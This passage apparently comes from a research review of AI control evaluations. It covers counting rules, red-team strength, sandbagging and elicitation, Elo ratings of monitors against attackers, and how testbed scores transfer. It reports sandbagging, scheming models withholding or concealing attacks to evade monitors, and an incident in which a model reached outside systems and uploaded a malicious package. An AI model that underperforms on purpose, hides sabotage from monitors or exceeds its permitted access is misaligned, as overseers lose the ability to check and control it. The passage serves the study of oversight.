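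The usual remedy is to hold some attacks back from the blue team and use them only for the final score. In the example above, held-out attacks of new kinds would give a score of 60% and expose the problem. Greenblatt and colleagues regard this as a minimum and say overfitting remains a concern even then. If the same people devise the held-out attacks, they may resemble the ones the blue team has already seen. Once the blue team has fixed a weakness that a held-out attack revealed, that attack is no longer useful for the next score. Greenblatt and colleagues would also have several red teams work independently before sharing ideas, and would pay red-team members more when they win, since the developer has an interest in a high score.

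### A margin that shrinks

In January 2025, Clymer thought control looked like it could support a robust safety argument mostly because the models at the time were "toddler programmers". Clymer expected to be very uncertain about how robust the safeguards were once AI systems matched the most talented humans and worked far faster.

The counting rule affects how much of a score comes from the attacker's weakness. Under the first rule, safeguards that caught nothing scored 95%. If a more skilful model completed all 100 attacks, that score would fall to zero without any change in the safeguards. The second rule avoids this mistake, but it can't correct for crude attacks that were caught because of their crudeness. If a better model could hide 30 of the 60 attacks caught in the original example, the score under the second rule would fall from 92.3% to 30/65, or 46.2%.

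A developer can respond by repeating the evaluation as its models improve. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest a full evaluation after, for example, every fourfold increase in effective training compute, a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing power. Quicker tests of ability after every 1.25-fold increase would show whether the model had improved unexpectedly fast. The red team works with the model the company means to deploy, so nobody has to extrapolate from a weaker one. Monitors can improve too. In the study by Shenoy and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32% of the flaws, compared with 17% for the human auditors, even though it couldn't run experiments. But models that strong may themselves be untrusted.

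Under this scheme, evaluators would see a shrinking margin as a falling score, so the evaluation wouldn't overstate safety. But this works only while the red team keeps pace with the model, and Korbak argues that it eventually can't. A human red team reaches a limit, and trusted AI systems would be too weak to make up the difference against a model that outperformed human experts in every intellectual field. An untrusted system might be strong enough to help but could withhold its best attacks, and the humans couldn't catch it because they couldn't have found those attacks themselves. Korbak concludes that, without research breakthroughs, nobody could run a proper control evaluation on such a model.

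There may be no clear point at which this happens. A member of Korbak's audience noted that AI abilities are uneven, so a model might find attacks that the red team can't well before it surpasses humans overall. Red-teaming might instead remain useful for some time after that. Korbak agreed, and said the main worry was whether the red team had missed any attack at all.

### Three ways for control to fail

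Greenblatt describes three ways control can fail. In the first, the evaluation shows danger, and the developer can't find safeguards that score acceptably. In the second, the developer stops trusting control evaluations because its models plan much better than the red team or have become too good at sandbagging. In the third, the developer wrongly believes that the evaluation works.

A control evaluation can overstate safety without anyone noticing only if the developer wrongly believes it is reliable. A low score may keep the company from using its model, but it doesn't make the model look safe. An unreliable evaluation may well give 95% when the true figure is 20%. A developer that knows the evaluation is unreliable disregards that score, but one that trusts it deploys the model.

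Greenblatt expects one of the two visible failures to come first if developers do a good job, because they can partly check whether an evaluation should work. For example, they can test whether their models are able to sandbag, and plot the red team's success against the time it has spent. If the red team is still improving when the evaluation ends, the score is provisional. Developers can also make more pessimistic assumptions as their doubts grow, instead of going straight from trusting the method to abandoning it.

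These checks might not reveal the shared blind spot Leike describes. A red team with the same blind spot as the monitor would run out of ideas and its results would level off, so its work would look complete. Greenblatt's prediction is therefore more convincing for weaknesses that a red team can find by trying harder than for those it shares with the safeguards.

Commercial pressure could also lead a company to change an evaluation in ways that hide a failure. If a company learned that its model was safe only with very expensive safeguards, just as a competitor was about to release a similar model, it would have a reason to prefer a more lenient judge, a narrower set of attacks or a different counting rule. Greenblatt and colleagues say their method depends partly on sound institutional judgment, because no specification is yet precise enough to replace it.

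## The case that the score alone settles neither

A third view is that a safety score can't overstate or understate the true figure until someone defines that figure. The arguments so far assume that it already exists. Even when the score is compared with a real deployment at the same audit budget and under the same counting rule, the evaluator still has to specify which scheming model and which deployment are meant. A developer might mean the model it will release next month, doing only coding work, or any model it might build in the next year, doing any kind of work. A score of 92.3% could be too low for the first and too high for the second.

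### What a success rate estimates

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ask when it makes sense to compare attack success rates from AI red teaming. Their main example is jailbreaking, in which testers try to get a chatbot to comply with harmful requests. The attack success rate is the share of those requests for which a judge, usually another AI model, decides the attack worked.

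They compare red teaming to a hypothetical medical trial in which 65% of patients survive for three years on a new treatment and 40% on the standard one. Doctors use these percentages to estimate the survival rates among all the patients who might receive each treatment, which statisticians call the estimands. A red team's success rate is also an estimate, but red teams often don't say what it estimates.

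To define the quantity it is estimating, a red team must specify what counts as success, which goals attackers have and how often each comes up, and what resources and information attackers can use. It must also specify how it combines several attempts at the same goal into one result.

Two success rates can be compared if they meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence: comparing the estimands, the quantities the tests are meant to measure, would support the conclusion. For example, if more patients survived two years on one treatment than survived three years on another, that would not show that the first treatment is better. The second is measurement validity: the tests measure those estimands.

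Chouldechova and colleagues give a published example that fails the first condition. A study reported success rates of 89% for its own jailbreaking method and 31% for a rival. But the first rate was based on the most promising of 392 responses to each request, and the second on a single response. An attack that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts (1 − 0.99³⁹²), so the gap is weak evidence that the study's method was better.

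The second condition can fail because of the judge. If the judge recognises some share of the real successes and wrongly counts some share of the failures, then:

measured rate = (share of successes recognised × true rate) + (share of failures miscounted × (1 − true rate))

Suppose that attacks on two systems both succeed 50% of the time, and the judge classifies 80% of the attacks on each system correctly. On the first system, it recognises 90% of successes but also counts 30% of failures as successes, which gives a measured success rate of 60%. On the second, it recognises 76% of successes and counts 16% of failures as successes, which gives 46%. The systems are equally safe but appear to differ by 14 percentage points.

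A test can also include the wrong goals. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activity. They thought answering would clearly break the rules for only one prompt, be borderline for seven, and be clearly acceptable for two.

### Two control evaluations side by side

Chouldechova and colleagues expect their argument to apply to other kinds of red teaming, but they don't discuss control evaluations, so extending it to control evaluations is an inference. Two recent evaluations show what that would involve: the LinuxArena work by Olmo and colleagues, and *Monitoring Untrusted Cyber-Offense Agents* by Chally and Jenish (2026). Chally and Jenish asked an AI agent to reproduce known software vulnerabilities and sometimes added a hidden side task.

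| | Olmo and colleagues | Chally and Jenish |
|---|---|---|
| Attack policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model | Qwen3 14B, a small open-weight model |
| Main tasks | Work on ten software systems | Reproducing 25 vulnerabilities that developers had already fixed |
| Side tasks | 92, including data theft and backdoors | Two, each of which leaves a harmless file |
| Size | 1,000 pairs of main and side tasks | 300 runs, half of them attacks |
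| Score | Caught ÷ (caught + successful and uncaught) | Caught ÷ all attacks |
| Main audit budget | 5% | 2% |

The counting rule alone could change the score a lot. In the earlier example, where the safeguards caught 60 of 100 attacks, the score would be 92.3% by Olmo and colleagues' rule and 60% by Chally and Jenish's. Someone who saw only the two scores would think one set of safeguards was much worse, although both scores come from the same results.

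This is the easiest difference to remove, because researchers who keep a record of every run can recount the results. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that correcting a mismatch afterwards is often impossible without detailed records.

Recounting wouldn't remove the differences in attackers and tasks, and whether those would raise or lower the scores is hard to tell. A small model should be easier to catch than a much stronger one. But a stray file is a weaker sign of sabotage than stolen data, and in Chally and Jenish's setting even honest work looks intrusive, so a monitor can't treat intrusive behaviour as a sign of an attack. A higher score on one evaluation would therefore be little evidence that its safeguards were better.

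Comparisons within one evaluation are more reliable. Chally and Jenish had eight monitors score the same runs, so the attackers and tasks were identical. Even so, the results depended on how they asked for the score. Their original instructions gave the monitor numerical bands, such as 0.9 to 1.0 for actions clearly unrelated to the task. When they described the levels in words instead, the probability that a monitor would score a random attack above a random honest run rose by about five percentage points on average, and by more than 15 for the monitor they had started with.

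The bands also made some audit budgets impossible. If a monitor gives most runs one of a few scores, no threshold selects only a small share of them. For some monitors, the smallest possible budget was between 83% and 99% of honest runs, so a result labelled "2%" would not have reflected a 2% budget. Without the bands, the smallest possible budget was never above 5.3%.

Chally and Jenish's measure of usefulness also failed. Control evaluations usually assume that the untrusted model is more useful than the trusted one, and Chally and Jenish tried to check this by counting how often each submitted an answer. The trusted model did so in 48% of honest runs and the untrusted model in only 5.3%. But the submission tool accepted any text, and in 18 of the 59 runs with a submission, the first one was just the word "reproduced". The untrusted model, though stronger, usually gave up early, while the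 trusted one kept going and then declared success. The count measured willingness to submit rather than usefulness, and Chally and Jenish abandoned their planned comparison of safety with usefulness.

### How far red teaming can be trusted

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that drew on more than 100 experts, notes that researchers have questioned whether red teaming can produce reliable and reproducible results. The team's members, their instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can significantly change the outcome. A red team that finds no risks hasn't shown that the risks are low, because bugs often escape detection, especially when the team has limited access or resources.

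These remarks concern red teaming in general, and control evaluations avoid part of the problem. Once a red team has written its attack policy, another laboratory can run the same policy on the same tasks and should get a similar score. The search for a good attack is harder to repeat. Two competent teams facing the same safeguards might find attacks that lead to scores of 95% and 80%, and a developer that hired only the first team would not know about the second score.

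Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a review of research priorities in AI safety, also says that the worst behaviour testers find is usually only a lower bound on the worst harm a model could do, so most evaluations tend to underestimate that harm. In a control evaluation, the score is therefore an upper limit on safety against the best attack available to the attack policy. But the attack policy has knowledge and practice that a real schemer might lack, so the safeguards might do better against the schemer than the score suggests. Unless the evaluator can estimate both the attacks the red team missed and how much its advantages helped, the score is neither an upper nor a lower limit on safety in deployment.

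Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation group METR doubts, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), that the wider field is ready for the audits many people now propose. Cotra writes that the field has no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful AI systems might work against human control or take over entirely. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. The companies' safety claims are also too vague for an outsider to verify or disprove.

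Cotra therefore thinks the most urgent need is to produce much more concrete evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Outside scientists could then form their own view of the risk and tell a demanding evaluator from a friendly one. Companies could also copy each other's methods and find out whether they work. Full openness isn't realistic, because companies need to protect trade secrets, and METR itself withheld the prompts and code behind its report on the Hugging Face hack.

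If evaluators published the outcome of each run in a control evaluation, the attacker's instructions and the audit threshold along with the score, readers could apply a different counting rule or leave out tasks that don't resemble their own deployment. They still couldn't use those records to work out how likely the model is to scheme.

### Conditional and total risk

A safety score is conditional on the model scheming. To know the total risk, a developer also needs the probability that its model schemes, which can matter more than the score.

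Suppose one company's safeguards score 95% and another's score 80%, both scores are accurate, and every attack that gets through causes harm. If the first company's model has a 20% chance of scheming, the risk of harm is 0.20 × 0.05, or 1%. If the second company's model has a 1% chance, the risk is 0.01 × 0.20, or 0.2%, which is one-fifth of the first company's risk despite the lower score.

The size of the harm matters too. Bengio and colleagues list three features of a deployment that affect the size: how critical the systems are that the AI works with, what resources the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. An agent with access to cloud computing can do things that a customer service chatbot can't, so two deployments with the same score can have very different expected losses.

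Searching for misbehaviour before deployment gives developers only a rough idea of the probability of scheming. Redwood Research's *Behavioral red-teaming is unlikely to produce clear, strong evidence* considers a developer that starts with a 20% probability that its model is scheming and wants only about a 1% chance of deploying a schemer. The developer would need evidence about 20 times as likely to come from an honest model as from a schemer. Redwood Research thinks a search that finds no misbehaviour might provide a factor of two, but even a factor of ten would be very hard to reach, since a schemer might behave well throughout.

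Searching harder creates the opposite problem, because even a model that isn't scheming will probably misbehave if testers try enough strange inputs. Dividing the odds of scheming by two lowers its probability from 20% to about 11%, and dividing them by 20 lowers it to about 1.2%. If the safeguards score 95%, the risk of harm is about 0.56% in the first case and 0.06% in the second. The developer's uncertainty about scheming therefore changes the risk estimate ninefold, even though the score is the same.

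### Harm without scheming

Total risk also includes disasters in which no model schemes. John Wentworth (2025), in *The Case Against AI Control Research*, argues that these account for most of the danger that AI will kill or permanently disempower humanity. Wentworth distinguishes a first stage, when companies have AI of roughly human ability that can do transformative work, from a second, when they have superintelligence. Control research deals with scheming in the first stage, but Wentworth expects most of the catastrophes to come in the second.

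On this view, the most important job for the earlier AI is to help solve the problem of making superintelligence safe. Wentworth thinks the most likely failure is that it produces "slop", meaning work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. Researchers can't safely test a solution by building a superintelligence and seeing what happens, so a company might wrongly believe it had solved the problem and go ahead and build one. This could happen without the AI deceiving anyone, even if the company had correctly concluded that it wasn't scheming.

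Wentworth accepts 2–20% as a sensible estimate of the chance that early AI schemes successfully, so the argument doesn't depend on scheming being negligible. If Wentworth is right, a deployment could have an accurate safety score of 99% and still contribute to a disaster, because safeguards that stop sabotage may do nothing about honest but mistaken research.

Shlegeris replied in the comments that this was a reasonable account of control's main limitations, but a very unconvincing reason to give control less than about 20% of the effort spent on safety research. Shlegeris thought that preventing early schemers from escaping or sabotaging research on a large scale was a robust way to reduce risk. The reply also counted getting useful research out of scheming models as part of control, but not getting it out of models that aren't scheming, so most of the slop Wentworth describes falls outside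 control's scope.

A commenter named Tyler gave a more direct answer by connecting the two stages. Someone could obtain an escaped model and use it to start a race to superintelligence. A model running secretly inside a company could do its own unmonitored research, and one that sabotaged safety research could leave humans less prepared for the second stage. If early scheming makes the second stage more dangerous in these ways, it accounts for more of the total risk than Wentworth's division suggests.

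About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that the two sides had found their main disagreement but hadn't argued it out. Wentworth expects scheming by early AI to be either unlikely or easy to fix compared with other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. Shlegeris had also acknowledged not having justified in detail a numerical estimate of the problem's importance, partly because that would require forecasting how powerful AI will develop.

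Another commenter put made-up numbers into Wentworth's model. If the risk of catastrophe is 10% in the first stage and 99% in the second, humanity's chance of surviving both is 0.90 × 0.01, or 0.9%. The commenter assumed that spending a billion dollars on control would cut the first risk to 5%, raising the chance of survival to 0.95%, and that spending the same amount on alignment would cut the second risk to 98%, raising it to 1.8%. The commenter concluded that both were worth billions. But alignment brings 18 times the benefit in this example, which supports Wentworth's ranking, though not the case for abandoning control. Halving the first-stage risk would look like a great success in a control evaluation, but here it raises the chance of survival by only 0.05 percentage points.

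## Are red teams as capable as a scheming model would be?

It is hard to check whether a red team is as capable as a scheming model would be, because nobody has a known schemer to compare it with. The red team mostly plans the attack, and the model in the test then has to carry it out. The red team might plan better than a schemer would, while the model might execute the plan worse.

### Planning and execution

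The red team probably has the better plan, since it has read the design of the safeguards, rehearsed against them and had weeks to think. But a schemer would have information of its own. *Red vs Blue, but for Evals* compares the contest between a scheming model and its testers to espionage. The model has probably learned a lot about the company in training. The company may at first know very little about the model's new abilities, and its red team can't plan attacks that use abilities it doesn't know about.

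How well an attack is executed depends on the model in the test, and the difference can be large. *LinuxArena* (2026), which introduced the testbed of the same name, compared attacks crafted by people with attacks produced by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The same small monitor, GPT-5 Nano, checked both sets, using a threshold that flagged 1% of honest steps. It missed 97% of the human-crafted attacks and 42% of the model's.

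The 42% figure is the relevant one for a company that deploys Opus 4.6, provided that the test elicited the model's best effort. If it didn't, the monitor would miss more of a real schemer's attacks than the test suggests.

### What elicitation has to assume

In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* (2025), Joshua Clymer describes elicitation as a substitution, in which the developer replaces the model it doesn't trust with a stand-in that should be at least as dangerous. When the stand-in replaces human criminals, the developer can compare their labour and skills. A red team of 100 full-time contractors, for example, is probably larger and more skilled than all the lone terrorists who might misuse a model combined. The developer can't make this comparison when the stand-in replaces a model that may be hiding what it can do.

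Developers have two main ways to build the stand-in. The easier one is to prompt a "helpful-only" model, which is trained to comply with any request, including harmful ones. The developer must assume that this training has removed every tendency to underperform. That is plausible for tendencies that show up across many tasks, because they will show up during the training too. It is less plausible for a model that holds back only on the few tasks that matter most to it, since the training may not include those tasks.

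The other way is to train the model on the dangerous task itself and measure it on separate test tasks. Clymer breaks the case for this method into three assumptions. First, a model that would hold back on the test tasks must also hold back on the training tasks, or training has nothing to correct. Second, holding back must lower the model's reward or raise its error during training. Third, training must remove the behaviour it penalises. If any assumption fails, the attack policy may be weaker than the model it represents, which would make the safety score too high.

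### Four ways to underestimate an attacker

Sandbagging is the most worrying failure because it would be deliberate. In the earlier example, the safeguards caught 60 attacks, five succeeded unnoticed and 35 failed, for a score of 60/65, or 92.3%. Suppose the model could have succeeded with ten of the 60 caught attacks unnoticed but deliberately let them be caught. Against a scheming model doing its best, the score would have been 50/65, or 76.9%, so the test would have overstated safety by 15.4 percentage points.

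In January 2025 Clymer thought models weren't yet capable of such targeted sandbagging, and listed signs that might reveal it later. A sandbagging model's results might fall below the trend of earlier models, or it might fail easy problems while solving hard ones. To avoid standing out, it could hold back on a wide range of tasks, but engineers would be trying to make it better at all of them. These signs are less useful for unfamiliar abilities. For example, nobody knows how well a model should be able to fool a probe of its internal activity, so a poor result wouldn't look suspicious.

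Later work makes sandbagging look more practical. Ward and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-ALT-DECEIT*, found that AI agents could lower their performance to a specified level, and that monitors seemed to have more trouble detecting this than detecting sabotaged code. Jordan and Joseph, in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, describe a game in which a red team prepared five models, some sandbagging and some honest, for a blue team to classify. The blue team classified only one correctly with its first set of techniques, which included tests that look only at a model's outputs. Random guessing would do that badly about 19% of the time, so the result doesn't show that the techniques were worse than chance, but it gives no reason to rely on them. Researchers had told or trained the models in both studies to underperform, so the results are evidence about ability and detection, not about how often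 models sandbag unprompted.

A refusal lowers the measured ability even if the model has no hidden plan. Its effect on the score depends on the counting rule. Suppose the red team in the example requests 200 attacks and the model refuses 100 of them at random. The safeguards catch 60 attacks and miss five, and the other 135, including the refused ones, come to nothing. Counting every attack as safe unless it succeeded unnoticed gives a score of 97.5%, up from 95%. Leaving out the attacks that came to nothing gives 92.3%, the same as before.

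That protection disappears if the refusals aren't random. If a model refuses the attacks it could have done best, or complies half-heartedly and gets caught, either rule would overstate safety. Training a helpful-only model should remove most refusals, because a general reluctance to do harm will show up as soon as the developer includes some dangerous tasks.

A red team's attack policy may also be weaker than a scheming model because it imitates humans. Models learn largely from human text, and developers may train the attack policy on human demonstrations as well, but the best strategy for a model may not be one a person would use. Clymer cites RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, where AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants did. An agent trained to copy those people might have done worse. People also can't demonstrate attacks beyond their own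 ability, although they can partly make up for this by spending a week on an example that the model would produce in five minutes.

Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations, because the model tries things and training rewards what works. However, a sandbagging model could avoid trying its best strategies, so training would never reward them. Clymer thinks people could often counter this by suggesting a strategy and checking that the model follows it. This works only for strategies people can think of.

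The last problem is a shortage of training tasks. Clymer imagines a developer with ten dangerous tasks who puts five in the training set and five in the test set. Collusion between copies is one of the test tasks, and the model holds back only on that one. Because collusion isn't in the training set, training doesn't correct this behaviour, and the developer concludes that the model can't collude. Suppose the safeguards would really stop 90% of attacks on nine of the tasks and 20% on collusion, but the test shows 90% on all ten. The true average is 83%, and the safeguards would stop only 20% of attacks by a schemer that chose to collude.

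All four problems raise the safety score, whereas training that teaches the model a new skill lowers it. Researchers can test elicitation by building a model that deliberately underperforms, for instance whenever its prompt lacks a password, and seeing whether elicitation recovers the hidden ability. Clymer considers success across several kinds of artificial sandbagging fairly strong evidence that elicitation works. But the test only covers abilities that the researchers already know how to bring out, and a model that sandbagged naturally might use a different mechanism.

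### Rating red teams and blue teams

A red team's strength can at least be compared with that of other red teams, even if it can't be compared with a schemer's. *Evaluating Red Team and Blue Team Capability for AI Control Research* (2026) does this with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Each attack is a match, which the blue team wins if it catches the attack and the red team wins if the attack succeeds unnoticed. Attacks that fail without being caught don't count, as under Olmo and colleagues' rule.

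The study fits this formula to the results:

log-odds of safety = (protocol + blue researcher) − (attacker + red researcher) + environment + game rules

The formula uses the logarithm of the odds of safety, which are the probability that the blue team wins divided by the probability that the red team wins. The protocol is the set of safeguards, here a single monitor, and the attacker is the model that attempts the sabotage. The researcher terms represent the skill of the people or AI systems that prepared each side. The environment term accounts for testbeds that favour one side, and the optional game-rules term accounts for differences in what the safeguards may do, such as whether they can only read actions or can also restrict them.

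The study then rescales the ratings so that the average is 1,000 and a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. A lead of *d* points therefore multiplies the odds by 10^(*d*/400), which is about 1.33 for 50 points. If a monitor stops 80% of attacks, its odds are 4 to 1, and a gain of 50 points would raise them to 5.33 to 1, or 84.2%.

The same conversion shows how much an uncompetitive red team would inflate a monitor's score. Suppose a monitor scores 95%, which is odds of 19 to 1, and a real schemer would rate 200 points above the red team. The odds would fall by a factor of about 3.2, to 6 to 1, and the true score would be 85.7%. Nobody can measure the 200-point gap, but a developer can at least use the conversion to state how large a gap its safeguards could tolerate.

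In the main experiment, six models each served as both monitor and attacker in LinuxArena, giving 36 pairings. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every monitor used a threshold that flagged 5% of honest runs. The test set had 60 honest tasks and 60 pairs of main and side tasks for the attacks. All the side tasks involved planting a weakness for later use, because such tasks were faster to run.

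The study ran the whole grid twice. In one version, every model received the same simple instructions for its role. In the other, an automated researcher built on Anthropic's Claude Code used separate training tasks to improve the instructions for both sides of each pairing, then kept them fixed during the test.

In both versions, safety mostly fell as the attacker became more capable and rose as the monitor did. To see which effect was stronger, the study subtracted each model's rating as an attacker from its rating as a monitor, and compared the difference with the model's score on the Epoch Capability Index, a general measure of ability. Without elicitation, the difference fell by 14 Elo for each point on the index, so models improved faster as attackers than as monitors. With elicitation, it rose by 16 Elo per point, so they improved faster as monitors.

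A gain of five points on the index corresponds roughly to a doubling of the length of task a model can complete, as METR measures it. Over those five points, the monitor's lead grows by 80 Elo on the trend with elicitation and shrinks by 70 on the trend without it. If the safety score starts at 80% and the same model plays both sides, after one doubling the score would be about 86% on the first trend and 73% on the second. A developer's forecast of whether monitoring will get safer or more dangerous could therefore depend on how much effort went into the prompts.

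The reversal itself is uncertain because each trend line is based on six models, the error bars are wide and the fit is weak. The study reports low to medium confidence in its empirical findings because it used few models and probably didn't elicit them enough. It suggests that elicitation made the monitors robust to many attackers. But if the automated researcher was better at improving monitors than at improving attackers, or if the strongest attackers held back, the elicited trend would favour monitors even if real schemers were gaining on them. The elicitation changed only the instructions, so it wouldn't have corrected such sandbagging.

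Refusals could have a similar effect. The study warns that a strong model that often refuses to attack looks much like a weak attacker, and it used its six models partly because they didn't refuse too often. A single rating also can't show that an attacker is good at one kind of sabotage and bad at another. With 12 ratings for 36 pairings, the formula reproduced each model's overall results but not those of some individual pairings.

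### Human and automated red teams

The Elo study also measured how much human feedback helps an automated researcher, though only for one pairing, with GPT-5 as the attacker and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the monitor. The automated researcher built one monitor on its own and another with human feedback. It then attacked both monitors, with and without human feedback.

Human feedback on the monitor was worth about 50 Elo, the 1.33-fold improvement in odds worked out above. The AI had tried one way of combining several readings by the monitor and given up on the idea too early, and the person suggested a better way. Human feedback on the attacker produced a small gain that was within the noise, according to the study.

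Even the blue team's gain may be partly noise. The standard error of the difference between the monitors would be roughly 56 Elo if each monitor faced 60 attacks from each of two attackers, every attack had a winner, and safety was about 80%. The study treats the gain as real because it also appeared in the training runs.

With GPT-5 carrying out the attacks, a better planner made little difference to the red team's result because execution was the limit. The human offered new strategies, but GPT-5 couldn't carry them out well, and the AI researcher had probably already explored the strategies that GPT-5 could use. The result also suggests that a model with time to experiment may plan attacks about as well as one with human help. If so, a red team's lead over a scheming model comes less from human talent than from its chance to do research and practise.

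In an earlier game at UK AISI, people devised the strategy for both sides. According to *AI Control Needs Redteaming*, in each of three rounds the blue team saw records of the red team's best attempt so far, then built a monitor from Claude Sonnet 3.7. The red team then received the monitor's full code and wrote new instructions for the attacker, Claude Opus 4.1, which it couldn't change in any other way.

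In *Async Control*, Cooper Stickland, Michelfeit and colleagues report that their best monitor catches 94% of attacks at a threshold that flags 1% of honest behaviour, so about 6% still succeed. Although it moved last, the red team improved by only about one percentage point per round against this monitor. Cooper Stickland said in a talk that an attack success rate of 0.1% would be closer to what was needed, and that red teams could become much more powerful.

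### How scores fall with more effort

A red team that has almost stopped improving may be close to the best possible attack, or it may be stuck. This matters for Greenblatt's suggestion that developers plot a red team's success against the time it has spent. Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, provide the clearest evidence that a flat stretch in such a plot can be misleading. Several of them had worked on the three-round game, and one of their starting prompts came from it.

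Griffin and colleagues held everything fixed except the attack policy. The monitor, which OpenAI had formerly used in production, ran on GPT-5.4 and watched an agent built on Qwen 3.8 27B, a smaller open-weight model. The agent configured cloud infrastructure in 30 combinations of a main task and a side task that weakened an organisation's security. They measured the miss rate, the share of completed attacks that the monitor didn't flag.

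The table gives the miss rate for each way of producing attacks, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Source of the attacks | Least effort | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | 0.2% (0.0–1.2) | 6.4% (2.6–11.1) |
| Training the model | 0.5% (0.0–1.9) | 20.8% (12.5–29.6) |
| Editing records of finished attacks | 0.3% (0.0–1.7) | 23.0% (10.8–36.8) |

If the attacking model had received only basic instructions, an evaluator would have concluded that the monitor caught at least 99.5% of completed attacks. With the strongest attacks, the figure was 77%. The red team had little success for several weeks before it found three ways past the monitor, and its early attempts at training either taught the model nothing or made it worse. A company that had allotted two weeks to red teaming might have stopped at the 99.5% estimate.

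The attackers improved mainly at concealment and only slightly at the sabotage itself. The model completed 79% of side tasks with both the basic and the best instructions, and 83% after training.

These results also give a rough idea of how much planning and execution each contribute. Better instructions, which improved the plan but left the model unchanged, raised the miss rate to 6.4%, while training the model that executes the plan raised it to 20.8%. But some of that increase may come from skill the model didn't have before training. As few as 5,500 training runs raised the miss rate from 0.5% to 5.1%, which could mean that the model already had the ability or that the ability is easy to teach.

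The highest figure is the hardest to apply to a schemer because a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote attacks after they had finished, using feedback on each version. A deployed model can't go back and revise what it has done. Nobody ran the rewritten actions, and an AI judge decided whether they would still have worked. The 20.8% and 23.0% are also statistically indistinguishable because the intervals are wide, and the training result comes from a single successful run.

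Other features of the study suggest that a real schemer could do better. The red team practised only against substitute monitors and received no feedback from the target monitor, so direct practice might have produced stronger attacks. The attacker was also less capable than the monitor, whereas AI companies usually deploy agents at least as capable as the models that monitor them.

No single attack method was best on every side task. On one task, the monitor missed 74% of the edited attacks but none of the trained model's. On two others, it missed a third of the trained model's attacks and almost none of the edited ones. If an attacker had used the most successful method for each of the five side tasks with enough data, the monitor's average miss rate would have been about 42%, nearly twice its rate against the best single method. This figure is probably too high because it selects the best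 results from small samples of 18 to 30 runs each. Still, it shows that taking the lowest overall score can overstate safety against an attacker that knows which method suits which task.

A weak or narrow red team can also mislead the blue team that learns from it. *AutoRed* used a reasoning model to improve both sides in a coding-backdoor setting, first separately and then by letting them adapt to each other. It then tested them on new tasks with a different kind of attack. The red team's success rose from 0% to 30%, but the contest went back and forth, and neither side settled on a best strategy.

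The best optimised monitor reached 90% safety in training and averaged 47% on the new tasks. A developer who reported the training score would have overstated safety on those tasks by 43 points. A simple threshold rule, which nobody had tuned to particular attacks, scored 100%.

*AutoRed* is a small project in one setting, and its published summary gives no sample sizes, so the 43-point drop is better read as an example than as an estimate of the usual error. The simple rule had an 85% chance of scoring a random attack above a random honest run, so it may have caught 100% of attacks partly by flagging more honest work. But the optimised monitor's chance was 50%, no better than a coin toss, and that comparison doesn't depend on where the threshold is set. The drop therefore looks like real overfitting to the opponents the monitor was trained against.

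### Arguing that an attacker is strong enough

A developer could respond to these results by always using the strongest attack policy it can build. But Griffin and colleagues argue that the more help a red team receives, the easier it is for the developer to dismiss a bad result as unrealistic. A developer that finds a miss rate of 23% can say that no deployed model could edit its own past. If the red team receives less help and the miss rate is 0.5%, the developer can't easily show that the test was conservative. In either case, it needs a separate argument for why the attacks in the test are informative about the ones it expects in deployment, and Griffin and colleagues consider this an unsolved problem.

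Even an extremely skilled red team can produce an attack policy that differs from a schemer in ways unrelated to skill. Evaluators usually give the attacker secret instructions and remove them before the monitor reads the record. The attacker may then mention a "side task" that, as far as the monitor can tell, nobody assigned, and monitors often cite the phrase when they flag the run. A real schemer would have no reason to use it, so this makes the score too high. Griffin and colleagues also found traces of the instructions that made the monitor more lenient, which makes the score too low. They don't know the size or direction of the overall effect.

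Griffin and colleagues note that even if a monitor had withstood all their attacks, that wouldn't be enough to show that it is reliable in deployment, because a deployed agent might get past it by behaving in a way that nobody tested. They cite an incident that Anthropic analysed in September 2026. During a cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 had been told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error let it reach real outside systems, where it uploaded a malicious software package. When Anthropic later ran its monitoring on the records, the monitoring flagged about 50% of the actions without the model's written reasoning but only about 1% with it, because the model was mistaken about its situation and its reasoning made the activity look permitted. Griffin and colleagues knew of no published attack policy that had produced this form of reasoning, and no monitor evaluation had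 caught the failure.

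## Do results from coding and bash testbeds predict results elsewhere?

Even a red team as strong as a real schemer tests the safeguards in only one environment, and a score that is accurate there can be wrong for a company's own systems. Researchers who design trials call this a problem of external validity. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises treating a single study's findings as informative about one specific configuration, because study conditions are often far from those in which people use AI.

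Olmo and colleagues measured transfer error between two testbeds in October 2026, since nobody can safely attack a company's live systems to measure it there. When they used safety scores from BashArena to predict scores on LinuxArena, the predictions were typically off by about ten percentage points.

### What differs between a testbed and a company

Testbed tasks differ from the work agents do elsewhere. BashArena reports drawing its tasks from about 22,000 popular questions on Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers help each other. One model rated the questions, and another turned the top 0.3% into tasks. That is only about 66 questions, so many of the 637 main tasks presumably share a source question. An AI company's agents may spend most of their time on private research code and training runs, which few people ask about on a public website.

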